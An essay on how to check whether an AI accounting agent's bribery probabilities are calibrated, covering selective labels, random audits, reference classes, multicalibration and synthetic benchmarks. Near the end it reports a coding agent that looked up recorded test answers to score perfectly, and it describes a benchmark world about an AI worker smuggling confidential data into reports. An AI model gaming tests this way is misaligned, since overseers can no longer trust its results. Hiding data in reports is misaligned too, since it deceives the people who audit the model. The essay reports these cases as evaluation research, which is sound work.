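A company can narrow the range by making an explicit assumption about the unresolved files. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) limits how much the average outcome can differ between cases with known and unknown results. If wrongdoing is at most 20 percentage points more or less common in the unresolved files than in the resolved ones, the range shrinks to between 75 and 96 percent. If the difference can be as large as 50 points, the range is 55 to 96 percent.

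Their approach also shows how large a hidden difference would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose the managers need the true share to be at least 80 percent. Then at least 500 of the 660 unresolved files, or 76 percent, must involve wrongdoing. The conclusion therefore fails if the unresolved files are just over 12 points less likely to involve wrongdoing than the resolved ones, which is not a large gap. Rambachan and colleagues did this with personal loans at a large Australian bank. Taken at face value, the data suggested that a credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculated how strong the hidden differences would have to be for this difference in accuracy to vanish.

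A bounded range also helps a company choose what to investigate next. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which bounds the average loss in the worst cases, ranks missing outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to the cost of learning it. A company could rank its 660 open files similarly and start with those that one phone call to a former employee might settle.

### Bail, and the lenient judge

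Labels that exist only for cases someone chose to investigate are called *selective labels*. The standard example is bail, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant or jail him until trial. If the judge releases him, the court later learns whether he came back and whether the police arrested him again. If he stays in jail, nobody learns what he would have done. A program that predicts misconduct therefore has labels only for people whom some judge considered safe enough to release.

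*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) offers a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 70 of another 100. Researchers know the outcomes for all 90 defendants the lenient judge released. They remove the 20 that the program rates as riskiest, then compare how many of the remaining 70 misbehaved with how many of the stricter judge's 70 did. If 7 of the program's 70 misbehaved and 10 of the stricter judge's did, the program chose better at the same release rate.

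The comparison is fair only if the court assigns defendants to judges at random, so that the two groups are alike. It also works only for release rates below the lenient judge's, and it cannot show what would have happened to the ten people that judge jailed.

A company could try contraction by randomly dividing reports between a compliance officer who opens many inquiries and one who opens few. But contraction uses only the program's ranking of people, so it tests discrimination, not calibration.

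Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, describe contraction as heuristic and set out conditions for learning actual probabilities from such data. Suppose each officer receives 100 reports, and an inquiry always finds the truth. The eager officer opens 50 and confirms wrongdoing in 40. The reluctant one opens 20 and confirms 17. The eager officer's 30 extra inquiries produced 23 extra confirmations, so the estimated share of all reports that involve wrongdoing is 23/30, or 77 percent. This is correct only if the reports that one officer would open and the other would not are typical of reports in general. Chen and colleagues consider such conditions overly strong. Without them, the eager officer's records establish only that the share is between 40 and 90 percent, since she confirmed 40 reports and cleared 10.

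Another popular solution is to assume that cases with the same recorded facts are alike whether or not they have labels. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single answer under that assumption, but only a range of answers when the decision-maker knows something that isn't in the records. Compliance officers often know such things. For example, an officer may open an inquiry because a manager paused for a long time on the telephone, and not record the pause.

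Hidden information of this kind can even reverse the apparent meaning of evidence. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) shows this for heart disease. When a heart tracing is normal, a doctor orders further tests only if something else worries her, such as the patient's pain. Among tested patients, a normal tracing can therefore seem to signal higher risk, although it doesn't among the rest. Similarly, a company probably investigates a tidy supplier file only after a tip-off. If half of the investigated tidy files turn out to involve corruption, an agent that gave them a 10 percent chance of it will look badly underconfident, even if 10 percent is right for tidy files as a whole.

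Some cases have practically no chance of a label. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County that receives over 15,000 calls a year. Call workers choose which reports to investigate, and only the investigated reports have a record of whether the authorities later removed the child from home. If every worker dismisses a certain kind of call, the sample of investigated reports contains none of that kind, so statisticians can't correct the sample as they often do, by giving extra weight to underrepresented kinds of case.

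Their remedy is to use the workers' judgment as the label wherever workers almost always dismiss a case. In an artificial version of the data, built so that those dismissals were correct, a model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the dismissed ones, and testing it only on investigated calls did not reveal this. On the real data the remedy made little difference to overall performance, probably because the workers dismissed few calls so consistently. It also assumes that agreement is a sign of correctness. If a company's officers have never opened an inquiry into the finance director, copying their judgment would label all the finance director's payments clean.

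### When the agent's own report starts the inquiry

A bail program being tested may have had no part in determining which defendants have known outcomes, but the accounting agent determines which files get labels. The compliance office hears only about files the agent rates at 90 percent or above, and a manager who is paying bribes won't investigate the rest.

Learning from those labels can make the agent worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a small lending example. There are two kinds of applicant, and all of them would repay. The lender's model accepts one kind, a tenth of the total, and rejects the other. The accepted applicants repay, and retraining on that result raises the model's confidence that their kind repays. Because the model has only one adjustable weight, retraining also raises its confidence that the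 rejected kind would default. No applicant's behavior has changed, yet the retrained model ends up as far as possible from the one that training on all the labels would have produced.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose training on the worst case instead. The lender sets the lowest and highest plausible chance of repayment for each rejected applicant, and the method trains on the more damaging possibility. In their lending simulations, this performed nearly as well as training with every label. However, the method needs plausible limits, and a company that knows nothing about its unreported files can only set them at 0 and 100 percent.

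The agent's stated probability may also influence the investigator. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges saw an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright suggests they had this effect because judges would bear less of the blame for mistakes.

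An investigator who clears a file marked "90 percent" takes a similar risk, while one who confirms it can point to the agent's figure if he turns out to be wrong. Suppose that, of 100 doubtful files, he would confirm 50 without seeing the figure and 65 after seeing it. The agent's apparent accuracy rises by 15 points, although the files are the same. Albright studied release decisions, not findings of fact, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Hiding the figure from the investigator would help, but he would also need some unflagged files mixed in without any mark, because otherwise he could infer that the agent had flagged every file he received.

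### Audits by lot

The most direct remedy is to investigate cases whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. An event like Andersen's collapse does this by accident. The same may happen on a smaller scale when a company changes auditors, or when a buyer's lawyers read all its contracts before a merger. Such events are rare, though, and while they show how likely wrongdoing is to be detected across a whole group of files, they don't establish whether there was wrongdoing in the many files outside it.

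The IRS's National Research Program audits a random sample of tax returns. It samples some kinds of return more heavily, then weights the results to represent the whole population. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) used 71,900 of these audits from 2010 to 2014 to train and test models, because they are free of selection bias. In 2014 alone, the IRS also carried out 791,900 ordinary audits of returns that it already had reason to suspect. Cook notes that tax authorities and insurers both tend to investigate cases that a model already rates as suspicious, which distorts the standard curves for measuring how well a model separates wrongdoing from innocent cases.

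Random audits are expensive because most of them recover little. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) reports that the American program audits about 15,000 returns a year, and that the number is falling and under pressure to be cut further. The study looks for ways to choose audits that recover money and still give a sound estimate of overall noncompliance.

Random enquiries are one of the main sources that HMRC, the UK tax authority, uses to estimate unpaid tax. In these enquiries it found errors in 53 percent of small companies' returns for 2021–22, according to Tax Adviser's *The Tax Gap*. But the sample is small. TaxWatch's *Not just vape shops* counts 17 audits per 100,000 businesses, against about 100 in other countries, and concludes that neither the level nor the trend of unpaid tax is certain. For years without fresh data, HMRC assumes that the percentage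 of tax unpaid has stayed the same. Tax Policy Associates' *Cash is our preferred method of payment* (2026) reports that when results arrived for 2018–19 to 2022–23, HMRC had to revise its estimates upward for every year.

A company could audit a few of its agent's files, chosen at random within each probability group. Choosing at random from all the files would waste effort, since most are probably in the low group. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), a study of police reports on road crashes, drew its checked sample according to the model's probabilities, so that it had enough of the scarce middle cases to test. For the accounting agent's 100 files, an auditor might draw ten from each group. If he found bribery in one of the ten files at 10 percent, five at 50 percent and six at 90 percent, scaling these up to the groups' sizes of 60, 20 and 20 would give an estimated 6 + 10 + 12 =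 28 files with bribery. The company would then have a fair estimate for each group and for the total, which it could compare with the agent's average.

Random audits still leave two gaps. They cover only the cases on the list they draw from. Tax Policy Associates points out that they miss people who have never filed a return, and an accounting agent likewise can't rate a bribe that a manager pays in cash from a private account. The auditor may also miss wrongdoing in the files he examines. If he finds 80 percent of it, he will confirm wrongdoing in only 72 percent of the cases that a perfectly calibrated agent rated at 90 percent.

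## Which group of cases the 90 percent refers to

Even a company with a true label for every file would have to decide which files to count. The *reference class* of a frequency such as 90 percent is the group of cases used to calculate it. For the eleven payments, the class might be all payments to suppliers, payments to consultancies, or payments to relatives of officials. The same evidence can justify very different probabilities depending on the class.

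Suppose files like the consultancy's turn up in 72 percent of firms that pay bribes and in 2 percent of firms that don't. The evidence is then 36 times likelier under bribery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the rule for turning such a ratio into a probability:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. If one firm in five pays bribes, the prior odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying by 36 gives posterior odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 90 percent. If one firm in 50 pays bribes, the posterior odds are 36 to 49, a probability of 42 percent. If one in 500 does, they are 36 to 499, or about 7 percent. The table shows the counts for 50,000 firms in each setting.

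| Firms that pay bribes | Bribing firms with such files | Honest firms with such files | Share with bribery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 7,200 | 800 | 90% |
| 1 in 50 | 720 | 980 | 42% |
| 1 in 500 | 72 | 998 | 7% |

A test set needs plenty of guilty firms, and a sample of 500 ordinary firms might include only one. But if an agent is perfectly calibrated on a set where one firm in five pays bribes, it will give the files it rates at 90 percent there the same rating in any other group of firms, unless it adjusts for the base rate. Where one firm in 500 pays bribes, the company's rule would produce 1,070 reports, of which 998 would be false. The agent's discrimination would stay the same, since a lower base rate reduces every probability without changing their order.

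A company that knew its own base rate could correct the figure by dividing the agent's odds by the prior odds in the test set and multiplying by its own prior odds: 9 ÷ (1/4) × (1/49) ≈ 0.73, or 42 percent again. Few companies know their rate. The estimate that one large company in ten commits securities fraud would give 80 percent, but securities fraud is a different offense. A company also belongs to many groups of firms, each with its own rate.

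### John Smith, and Alfred at the rodeo

The logician John Venn described the problem in 1866. Any person or thing has indefinitely many properties, so it belongs to indefinitely many classes. In *The Objective Bayesian Conceptualisation of Proof and Reference Class Problems*, Franklin recounts Venn's example of the probability that John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged 50, will live to 61. John Smith belongs to both the class of Englishmen aged 50 and the class of consumptives, which have different survival rates.

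The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class and proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For the accounting agent, payments to officials' relatives would be a better class than payments in general. This rule works when each class is contained in the next, but many classes only partly overlap.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) repeats an example from the philosopher Renée Bolinger. A thousand people attend a rodeo, and only ten of them paid. Ten of the spectators are former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid. Three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout. The probability that he did not pay is 99 percent based on all spectators, 10 percent based on the former scouts and 33 percent based on the Canadians. The narrowest class, Canadian former scouts, contains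 only Alfred, so it provides no statistics.

The accounting agent will often be in this position. A company may have enough records on consultancies and on officials' relatives, but records on only one consultancy owned by an official's brother.

### Calling it a degree of belief

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that every useful account of probability faces the problem of choosing a group of cases. If he is right, the problem remains even if the 90 percent is the agent's degree of belief about this one case rather than a frequency within a group.

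Hájek starts from the idea that a theory of probability should guide people on how confident to be when they have to act. To do that, it has to base the probability of a case on something other than the person's own opinion. He goes through the main theories and finds that this basis always depends on how one classifies the case. Frequentists count how often an outcome occurs in a chosen class of cases. The classical theory divides the number of favorable possibilities by the total number, so its answer depends on how one lists them. In the propensity theory, a probability is the tendency of a kind of situation to produce a result, and every situation is of many kinds at once. In the logical theory, a probability is how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, so it changes with the evidence one includes.

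That leaves subjectivism, which treats a probability as somebody's degree of belief. A subjectivist can avoid reference classes by accepting any beliefs that obey the laws of probability. But then an agent that says 90 percent about the payments and an agent that says 5 percent are equally correct, and neither figure is a reason to act. Hájek calls accounts like this "no-theory" theories. If the subjectivist adds that beliefs should match known frequencies, somebody has to choose which group of cases those frequencies come from.

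Hájek concludes that probability is fundamentally conditional. Bribery has a probability only given some other fact, such as that the payee is a consultancy or that the payee is an official's relative. He concedes that this leaves open which conditional probability should guide a decision. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly holds that the real problem is to find the objective considerations that ought to constrain degrees of belief, not to choose between interpretations of probability.

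A company that uses the 90 percent to decide who hears about the payments needs guidance, whichever theory supplies it. That remains true even if a critic rejects Hájek's starting point and says that a theory of probability has to explain only what probabilities are.

### Seven trips and 117 other smugglers

An American court tried to settle a question of this kind with statistics. In December 1991, customs officers at John F. Kennedy Airport found that Charles Shonubi had swallowed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. He had made seven earlier trips to Nigeria since September 1990. Federal guidelines based his sentence on the total he had smuggled, including uncharged amounts. For the last load alone, they called for 78 to 97 months in prison. Judge Jack Weinstein multiplied that load by eight, for the eight trips, and imposed 151 months, but an appeals court sent the case back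 for lack of specific evidence about the earlier trips.

The government then hired an analyst, David Boyum. Weinstein's 1995 opinion in *United States v. Shonubi* describes how Boyum obtained the weights of heroin seized from 117 Nigerian swallowers at the same airport over the same period. His computer picked seven of those weights at random, added them up, and repeated this 100,000 times. Boyum concluded there was a 99 percent chance that Shonubi had carried at least 2,090.2 grams across the seven trips.

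The 99 percent depended heavily on the assumption that the weights of Shonubi's seven loads were unrelated, as if seven different smugglers had carried them. Light and heavy loads then tend to cancel out. If each smuggler instead always carries the same amount, a total of 2,100 grams or more requires at least 300 grams per trip. Of the 117 smugglers, 96 carried that much, so the chance based on them alone is 82 percent. Under this assumption, Shonubi's own last load would be better evidence than anybody else's. Running the simulation more times would not have helped. David Schum and Peter Tillers, two court-appointed experts, remarked that 100,000 trillion invented numbers would have brought Boyum no closer to the truth about Shonubi.

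The comparison with the 117 smugglers was also doubtful. All of them had been caught, but nobody caught Shonubi on the seven trips in question. Michael Finkelstein, the defense's statistician, pointed out that small loads may escape detection more often and that a smuggler may carry less at first. Testing the second possibility required knowing how many trips each of the 117 had made, which the customs data did not include. Schum spent three hours filling 103 balloons with powdered sugar and decided that nobody could swallow so many on a first attempt. Weinstein thought that smugglers soon learned to carry nearly full loads.

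The sentence, however, did not require 2,090 grams, because the relevant bracket began at 1,000 grams for all eight trips. Schum and Tillers assumed that Shonubi had started with 42 grams, the smallest load among the 117, and worked up to 427.4 grams. Two different learning curves gave totals of 1,930 and 1,479 grams. The estimate of 2,090 grams therefore depended on the assumptions, but the total stayed above 1,000 grams under both curves, at least if he was smuggling on every trip.

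Weinstein imposed 151 months again, and the appeals court overturned the sentence again. Newman (1997), in *United States v. Shonubi*, objected that the estimate rested on "what 117 other people had done". Prosecutors had also estimated the last load by weighing only four of its 103 balloons, but a chemist had chosen those four at random from the balloons Shonubi himself carried. Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Shonubi* (1997) reports that Weinstein then reduced the sentence.

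Gastwirth, Freidlin and Miao (2000) took the statisticians' side in *Shonubi case as an example of the legal system's failure*. They found that the total exceeded 1,000 grams even on the reading most favorable to Shonubi, though a figure above 3,000 was unstable because it depended on a few extreme loads. Both sides may be right, since the appeals court ruled on what evidence can justify punishment, not on how much heroin Shonubi probably carried. A company could adopt a similar rule and let its agent report only on the basis of evidence about the supplier in question. But judging that evidence would still require some knowledge of other firms, since missing timesheets are suspicious only because honest consultancies usually keep them.

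### Whether the choice of class is arbitrary

Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, who want jurors to compare explanations instead of multiplying probabilities, argued from such cases in 2007 that nothing in nature picks out one reference class over another, so a likelihood ratio is an arbitrary measure of the evidence's strength. Their argument applies to the likelihood ratio of 36 as well as to the base rate. In a small town where officials' relatives own many of the businesses, 6 percent of honest firms might have files like the consultancy's, instead of 2 percent. The ratio would then fall to 12, and the 90 percent to 75. Rhee (2007), in *Probability, Policy and the Problem of Reference Class*, adds that people often choose the class by informal judgment, so the resulting number only seems objective.

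The legal scholar Dale Nance replied that experts can use several classes at once and report a range. DNA experts already do this. In a Florida murder case, one gave the chance of a coincidental match separately for African-Americans, Caucasians and southeastern Hispanics, since the killer could have belonged to any of them. Such a range is honest but may be too wide to act on. An agent that reported "between 7 and 90 percent" would not help the compliance officer decide what to do. Picking the end of the range that favors the accused isn't a general solution either. If a DNA profile matches one person in ten in one population and one in 100 million in another, always using the one in ten would sometimes discard nearly all of a match's value as evidence.

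Mark Colyvan and Helen Regan treat the problem as uncertainty about which statistical model is right. On this view, the mistake in the Shonubi case was to state 99 percent as if Boyum's model were certainly right. An agent that thought its firm equally likely to belong to the one-in-five group and the one-in-fifty group would average the two base rates to get 11 percent, which makes the probability of bribery 82 percent. That figure reflects the agent's uncertainty about which group applies, but the agent has to assign a probability to each model, and those probabilities are open to the same dispute.

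Cheng's *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009) applies the methods statisticians use to choose between models to the choice of a reference class. A class that is too broad hides real differences between cases, while one that is too narrow leads people to mistake chance for a pattern. Measures such as Akaike's information criterion (AIC) balance these two errors, and a lower score is better. AIC is twice the number of quantities a model estimates, minus twice the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the data.

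Suppose the agent has rated 200 files at 90 percent, and an infallible auditor has checked them all. Of the 100 files about purchases from suppliers, 98 involve wrongdoing. Of the 100 about employees' expense claims, 82 do. A model with one rate for all 200 files has an AIC of 132.0, and a model with a separate rate for each kind has an AIC of 117.9. Lower is better, so the split is worth making. If the auditor instead split the files into two groups of 100 by the first letter of the employee's name, and found wrongdoing in 91 files in one group and 89 in the other, the AIC would be 133.8, and he should keep the files together.

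So the choice of reference class isn't arbitrary when there are data to judge it by. But the method compares only the classes somebody proposes, and it needs cases with known answers. Any bias in how those answers were determined also affects the comparison.

Franklin is even more optimistic. He quotes Colyvan and Regan's statement that there is "no principled way" to establish that a class is relevant, and replies that people and animals could not survive without telling relevant classes from irrelevant ones. For him, a feature is relevant if it varies with the outcome, and the ideal class contains the cases that share all the relevant features. In Shonubi's case, the relevant features were being Nigerian, carrying drugs, and landing at Kennedy in that period. His job as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge was irrelevant.

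Franklin accepts that such a class may contain too few cases for a reliable estimate, as Alfred's does. One then has to weigh larger classes against each other, which he calls a difficult problem on which work continues. His rule also considers only recorded features. The number of earlier trips may well have mattered for Shonubi, but the customs data did not include it. For the accounting agent, the relevant feature might be an unrecorded conversation over dinner.

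### One average, two errors

Over the 200 files, the agent is perfectly calibrated, since 180 of them involve wrongdoing. But its 90 percent figure is 8 points too low for procurement and 8 points too high for expenses. If the agent reports all 200, it makes 2 false accusations in procurement cases and 18 against employees who filed expense claims. The overall check does not reveal this difference.

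A stricter test would also require calibration within subsets. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) considered a weather forecaster who learns each day whether it rained. He proved that a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability and who updates them on what happens, expects to be well calibrated in the long run. This holds for the whole sequence of days and for any subsequence a tester picks using only what the forecaster knew beforehand, such as "days after a wet day". The tester may not pick days after seeing their weather, since he could then choose only the dry ones.

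This approach avoids one form of the reference-class problem. The tester groups days by the forecast and by his selection rule, then compares the forecast probability with how often it rained. He doesn't need a set of identical days to define the "true" probability of rain on one of them, and *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* expresses doubt that forecasters would even agree on such a set.

Dawid thought the theorem undermined the idea that coherence is enough. A coherent forecaster is certain in advance that he will turn out to be calibrated, so he rules out discovering that he is systematically wrong. But he can be wrong, as Oakes (1985) shows by describing a world in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it, so the forecaster never becomes calibrated. People, unlike the weather, can react to forecasts in this way. A manager who learns which payments the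 agent rates at 10 percent can make his bribes look like those payments.

The theorem also assumes that the forecaster learns the outcomes. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) explain in *A subjectivist view of calibration* that without this feedback, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of cases that is exchangeable, meaning that swapping the cases would not change the forecaster's probabilities. Supplier files that differ in amount, payee and country are not exchangeable, so an accounting agent that rarely learns the truth can't take its own coherence as a sign that it is calibrated.

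Dawid later showed in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985) that two sequences of forecasts that both pass a sufficiently strict test of this kind must agree in the long run. The agreed values are objective, but they depend on the information the forecasters use. For the same file, an agent that reads only invoices could correctly give a probability of 60 percent, and an agent that also reads emails could correctly give 95 percent.

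### Multicalibration

Dawid's result concerns an endless sequence of forecasts. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, developed a version for limited data, which they call *multicalibration*. Somebody first draws up a list of groups, which may overlap. The agent is multicalibrated if, for every group S on the list and every probability v that it states,

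| v − share with wrongdoing among the members of S rated v | ≤ α

where α is the error that the tester will tolerate. With α at 5 percentage points, the agent in the example passes over all 200 files and fails for procurement and for expenses.

A program can repair the predictions by repeatedly finding a group and a stated value where the error is too large and moving those predictions toward the observed share. In the example, it would change 90 percent to 98 percent for procurement and to 82 percent for expenses. The Brier score would fall from 0.090 to 0.0836, a drop equal to the square of the 8-point error. Every correction lowers the score, which cannot go below zero, so the program must eventually stop. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the corrected predictions are at most slightly less accurate than the original ones. Under the company's rule, the agent would now report the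 procurement cases directly but would have to ask the manager about the expense claims.

Multicalibration removes much of the need to choose a single class, because one set of predictions can match the observed frequency in thousands of overlapping classes. But it doesn't determine the probability for one file, since a single file has no frequency to match. Two agents could both be multicalibrated on the same list while one gives the eleven payments 90 percent and the other gives them 60 percent.

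Roth and Tolbert show that such disagreement cannot persist across many files. If one agent gives a probability of 90 percent and another gives 60 percent for each of the same 1,000 files, at least one must be off by 15 points or more, whatever the true share is. The files on which they disagree form a new reference class. A tester can label some of them, correct the agent that is wrong, and look for further disagreement. Roth and Tolbert calculate that about 34,000 labeled cases, leaving aside constant factors, would bring two fairly accurate models to within 5 points of each other on 95 percent of cases. They consider that number reasonable for hospitals and insurers. A company whose investigators resolve a few dozen suspected bribes a year could not label nearly that many, and each extra group on the list requires more labeled cases.

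The labels also have to come from the right population. An agent multicalibrated on a test set where one firm in five pays bribes is not guaranteed to be calibrated in a population where one in 500 does, unless ordinary firms were among the groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues warn that the guarantee may mean little where a group has few examples or where the recorded attributes cannot identify its members. Multicalibration also does not correct unfair data, such as clean labels for a finance director whom nobody has ever investigated.

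Someone still has to list the groups. The mathematics works for any groups that are large enough, but it doesn't determine whether to group payments by country, size or approver. A manager who takes bribes would have good reason to leave out the group of payments he approved. An outside auditor is a better choice to write the list than the departments whose payments the agent reads, and can add a group whenever a false report suggests one.

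### Classes that nobody should use

Some classes are objectionable even though they predict well. Suppose one in five firms with northern owners pays bribes, compared with one in fifty firms with southern owners. Given evidence with a likelihood ratio of 36, an agent that took the owner's region into account would state 90 percent for a northern firm and 42 percent for a southern firm with an identical file, and would report only the northern one. An honest northern owner would run a higher risk of accusation because of what other northerners had done.

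The legal scholar Christian Dahlman therefore adds a moral test to the statistical tests of homogeneity and robustness. He asks whether using a class puts the people in it at an unfair disadvantage. On this view, the company should avoid ethnic and socioeconomic classes even where they are relevant, because using them deepens prejudice. The measured rates may also be wrong if investigators have always examined northern firms more closely.

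Ignoring the owner's region also causes errors. With equal numbers of northern and southern firms, the agent would state 82 percent for every such file, about 40 points too high for the southern firms. An honest southern owner might reasonably object that the agent had ignored information in the owner's favor.

Sometimes a better feature removes the conflict. Roth and Tolbert tell a story about the historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black. At his club in Washington, a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were Black and few of the members were, so race was some evidence of who worked there. But every attendant wore a uniform, and Franklin did not. Similarly, a company can test its agent's calibration separately for northern and southern owners without letting the agent see the region. If calibration differs between the two groups,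 the company can look for something in the firms' conduct that explains the gap, such as whether the compliance office approved the payments.

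## Invented cases with known answers

A tester who invents the supplier files can decide what happened in each one, so nobody has to investigate. A *synthetic case suite* is a set of invented case files whose makers fix the answers or the exact probabilities. Suites with fixed answers test different abilities from suites with fixed probabilities.

When the makers of an invented case set its answer, the text usually contains everything a reader needs to reach it. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that return probabilities directly instead of writing text, includes a suite of such cases. Programs generate the cases and derive each answer from stated rules. In one task, the model reads a request and a list of numbered policy clauses, then judges whether the request complies and, if not, which clause it breaks. A similar case for the accounting agent might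 quote the company's ban on unapproved payments to officials' relatives and describe a payment to an official's brother that nobody approved.

A perfect reader would be certain of every such answer. If the agent says 90 percent, the other 10 percent can only reflect the risk that it misread the file or misapplied the rule. The eleven payments are in doubt for a different reason. The consultancy may have given its advice by telephone, which even the most careful reading would not reveal.

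Sharma and colleagues removed a line from some customer support tickets so that two priority levels fitted equally well. A sensible model would have split its probability between the two. A family of open models did so, but Jev, a commercial model, put an average of 89 percent on one level. An agent that behaved like Jev would be very sure about bribery even when the file lacked the deciding document.

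### How to fix a probability

*ProbabilityBench*, which Dai and colleagues published in October 2026, contains three invented worlds, with some information deliberately left out of every case. In one world, a model reads a memo about a company and estimates the probability that the company will default on its debts within a year.

The makers start with eight hidden factors, such as how much cash the company generates, how large its cash reserve is and how soon its loans fall due. Each factor has three levels, and the makers assign a probability to every combination. Most factors take their lowest level with probability 0.48, the middle one with 0.27 and the highest with 0.25, though some depend on each other. For example, companies that generate a lot of cash are slightly more likely to have a large reserve.

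Under a fixed rule, the company then defaults if its resources, plus a random adjustment, are smaller than its obligations. The adjustment is zero in 76 percent of cases, +1 and −1 in 9 percent each, and +3 and −3 in 3 percent each.

The memo reveals only some of this. It never mentions the adjustment, and at the middle level of difficulty it also omits the cash reserve. Several hidden states can therefore produce the same memo, and some of them end in default while others don't. The correct probability follows from adding them up:

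P(default | memo) = (total probability of hidden states that fit the memo and lead to default) / (total probability of hidden states that fit the memo)

For example, the memo for a company in a growing economy might report moderate cash generation (5 units), some access to new loans (2), heavy interest payments (3) and a lot of debt due soon (6). The company would then have 7 units, plus its unknown reserve, to cover obligations of 9.

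| Hidden cash reserve | Probability | Resources | Chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 8 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 10 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 12 | 0 |

With a reserve of 1, the company defaults unless the adjustment is positive, so the probability of default is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. With a reserve of 3, it defaults only if the adjustment is −3, which has a probability of 0.03. The correct answer for this memo is therefore 0.48 × 0.88 + 0.27 × 0.03 ≈ 0.43.

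Language models read prose, so the makers also had to turn the factors into sentences without changing the probability. Dai and colleagues prove that the probability stays the same if the text meets two conditions. It must depend only on the facts the memo is supposed to reveal, and a reader must be able to recover all of those facts from it. Their program meets both conditions by using one fixed phrase for each level of each factor.

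The other two worlds work similarly. In one, a committee accepts or rejects a scientific paper. In the other, an auditor asks whether an AI worker has smuggled confidential information into a routine report. Some innocent reports look suspicious by coincidence, so the auditor can't be certain even after seeing everything the memo can show.

### Sixteen models and 25 examples

Dai and colleagues tested eight decision models, which return a probability directly, and eight ordinary language models. Each model judged 300 new memos per world in each of three rounds. Before each new memo, the model saw 25 other memos with their outcomes, from which it could learn how that world worked.

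The testers knew the right probability p for every memo, so they could compare it with the model's stated q without using any labels. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The part of the log loss that the model could have avoided is zero when its stated probability, q, equals the correct probability, p. If the correct probability is 90 percent, an answer of 80 percent adds 0.04 to the loss, 60 percent adds 0.23 and 99.9 percent adds 0.37. A single file is therefore enough to show an error.

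GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average KL on peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. Decision models were much cheaper and made up most of the models that no rival beat on both price and quality.

Extra examples did not always help. On peer review, Jev's average KL fell from 0.248 with no examples to 0.203 with 50, but GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 0.199 to 0.411. The figures that Dai and colleagues publish for this world imply that a forecaster who gave every paper the overall acceptance rate of 24 percent would score about 0.36, which is better than Luna did with 50 examples.

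A KL score of zero is not a realistic target, however. Dai and colleagues calculate that, at the hardest setting of the credit and peer-review worlds, 50 examples would cover only about 1 to 4 percent of the possible combinations of factor levels, weighted by how often they occur, which is too few for even an ideal learner to work out every probability. The KL scores therefore rank the models but do not show how close any of them came to the best possible result.

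Exact probabilities also expose cheating. Dai and colleagues let a coding agent see the recorded outcomes of the test memos while it wrote a program to predict them. One of its credit programs looked up the answers and got all 500 right. When the testers scored the same predictions against the exact probabilities, the program's expected accuracy was 96.1 percent, below the 97.5 percent that the best honest reader would achieve.

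### A suite for the accounting agent

A small suite of this kind for bribery needs one hidden fact, whether the firm pays bribes, and two signs that may appear in its files. One sign is that no evidence of the consultancy's work exists, and the other is that its prices are far above the market rate. Suppose the makers decide that one firm in five bribes. Work is missing in 90 percent of the bribing firms' files and 15 percent of the honest firms'. Prices are inflated in 60 percent and 10 percent respectively. Once it is settled whether a firm bribes, the two signs are independent. In 10,000 firms, the makers would expect these numbers:

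| Signs in the file | Bribing firms | Honest firms | Share with bribery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing work and inflated prices | 1,080 | 120 | 90% |
| Missing work only | 720 | 1,080 | 40% |
| Inflated prices only | 120 | 680 | 15% |
| Neither | 80 | 6,120 | 1.3% |

An agent that reads a file with both signs should give a probability of bribery of exactly 90 percent. If the file leaves out the prices, the first two rows must be added together. They contain 3,000 firms with missing work, of which 1,800 bribe, so the right answer is 60 percent.

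The right answer is 90 percent only if the agent knows the base rate of one in five and the four frequencies. An agent that assumed a base rate of one in 50 would correctly arrive at 42 percent from the same file. The agent also needs to know that the signs are independent. If honest firms with missing paperwork tended to be badly run, so that 30 percent of them also overpaid, the number of honest firms with both signs would rise from 120 to 360, and the right answer would fall to 75 percent. Finally, the agent must know that the makers picked the firm at random and not because somebody had complained.

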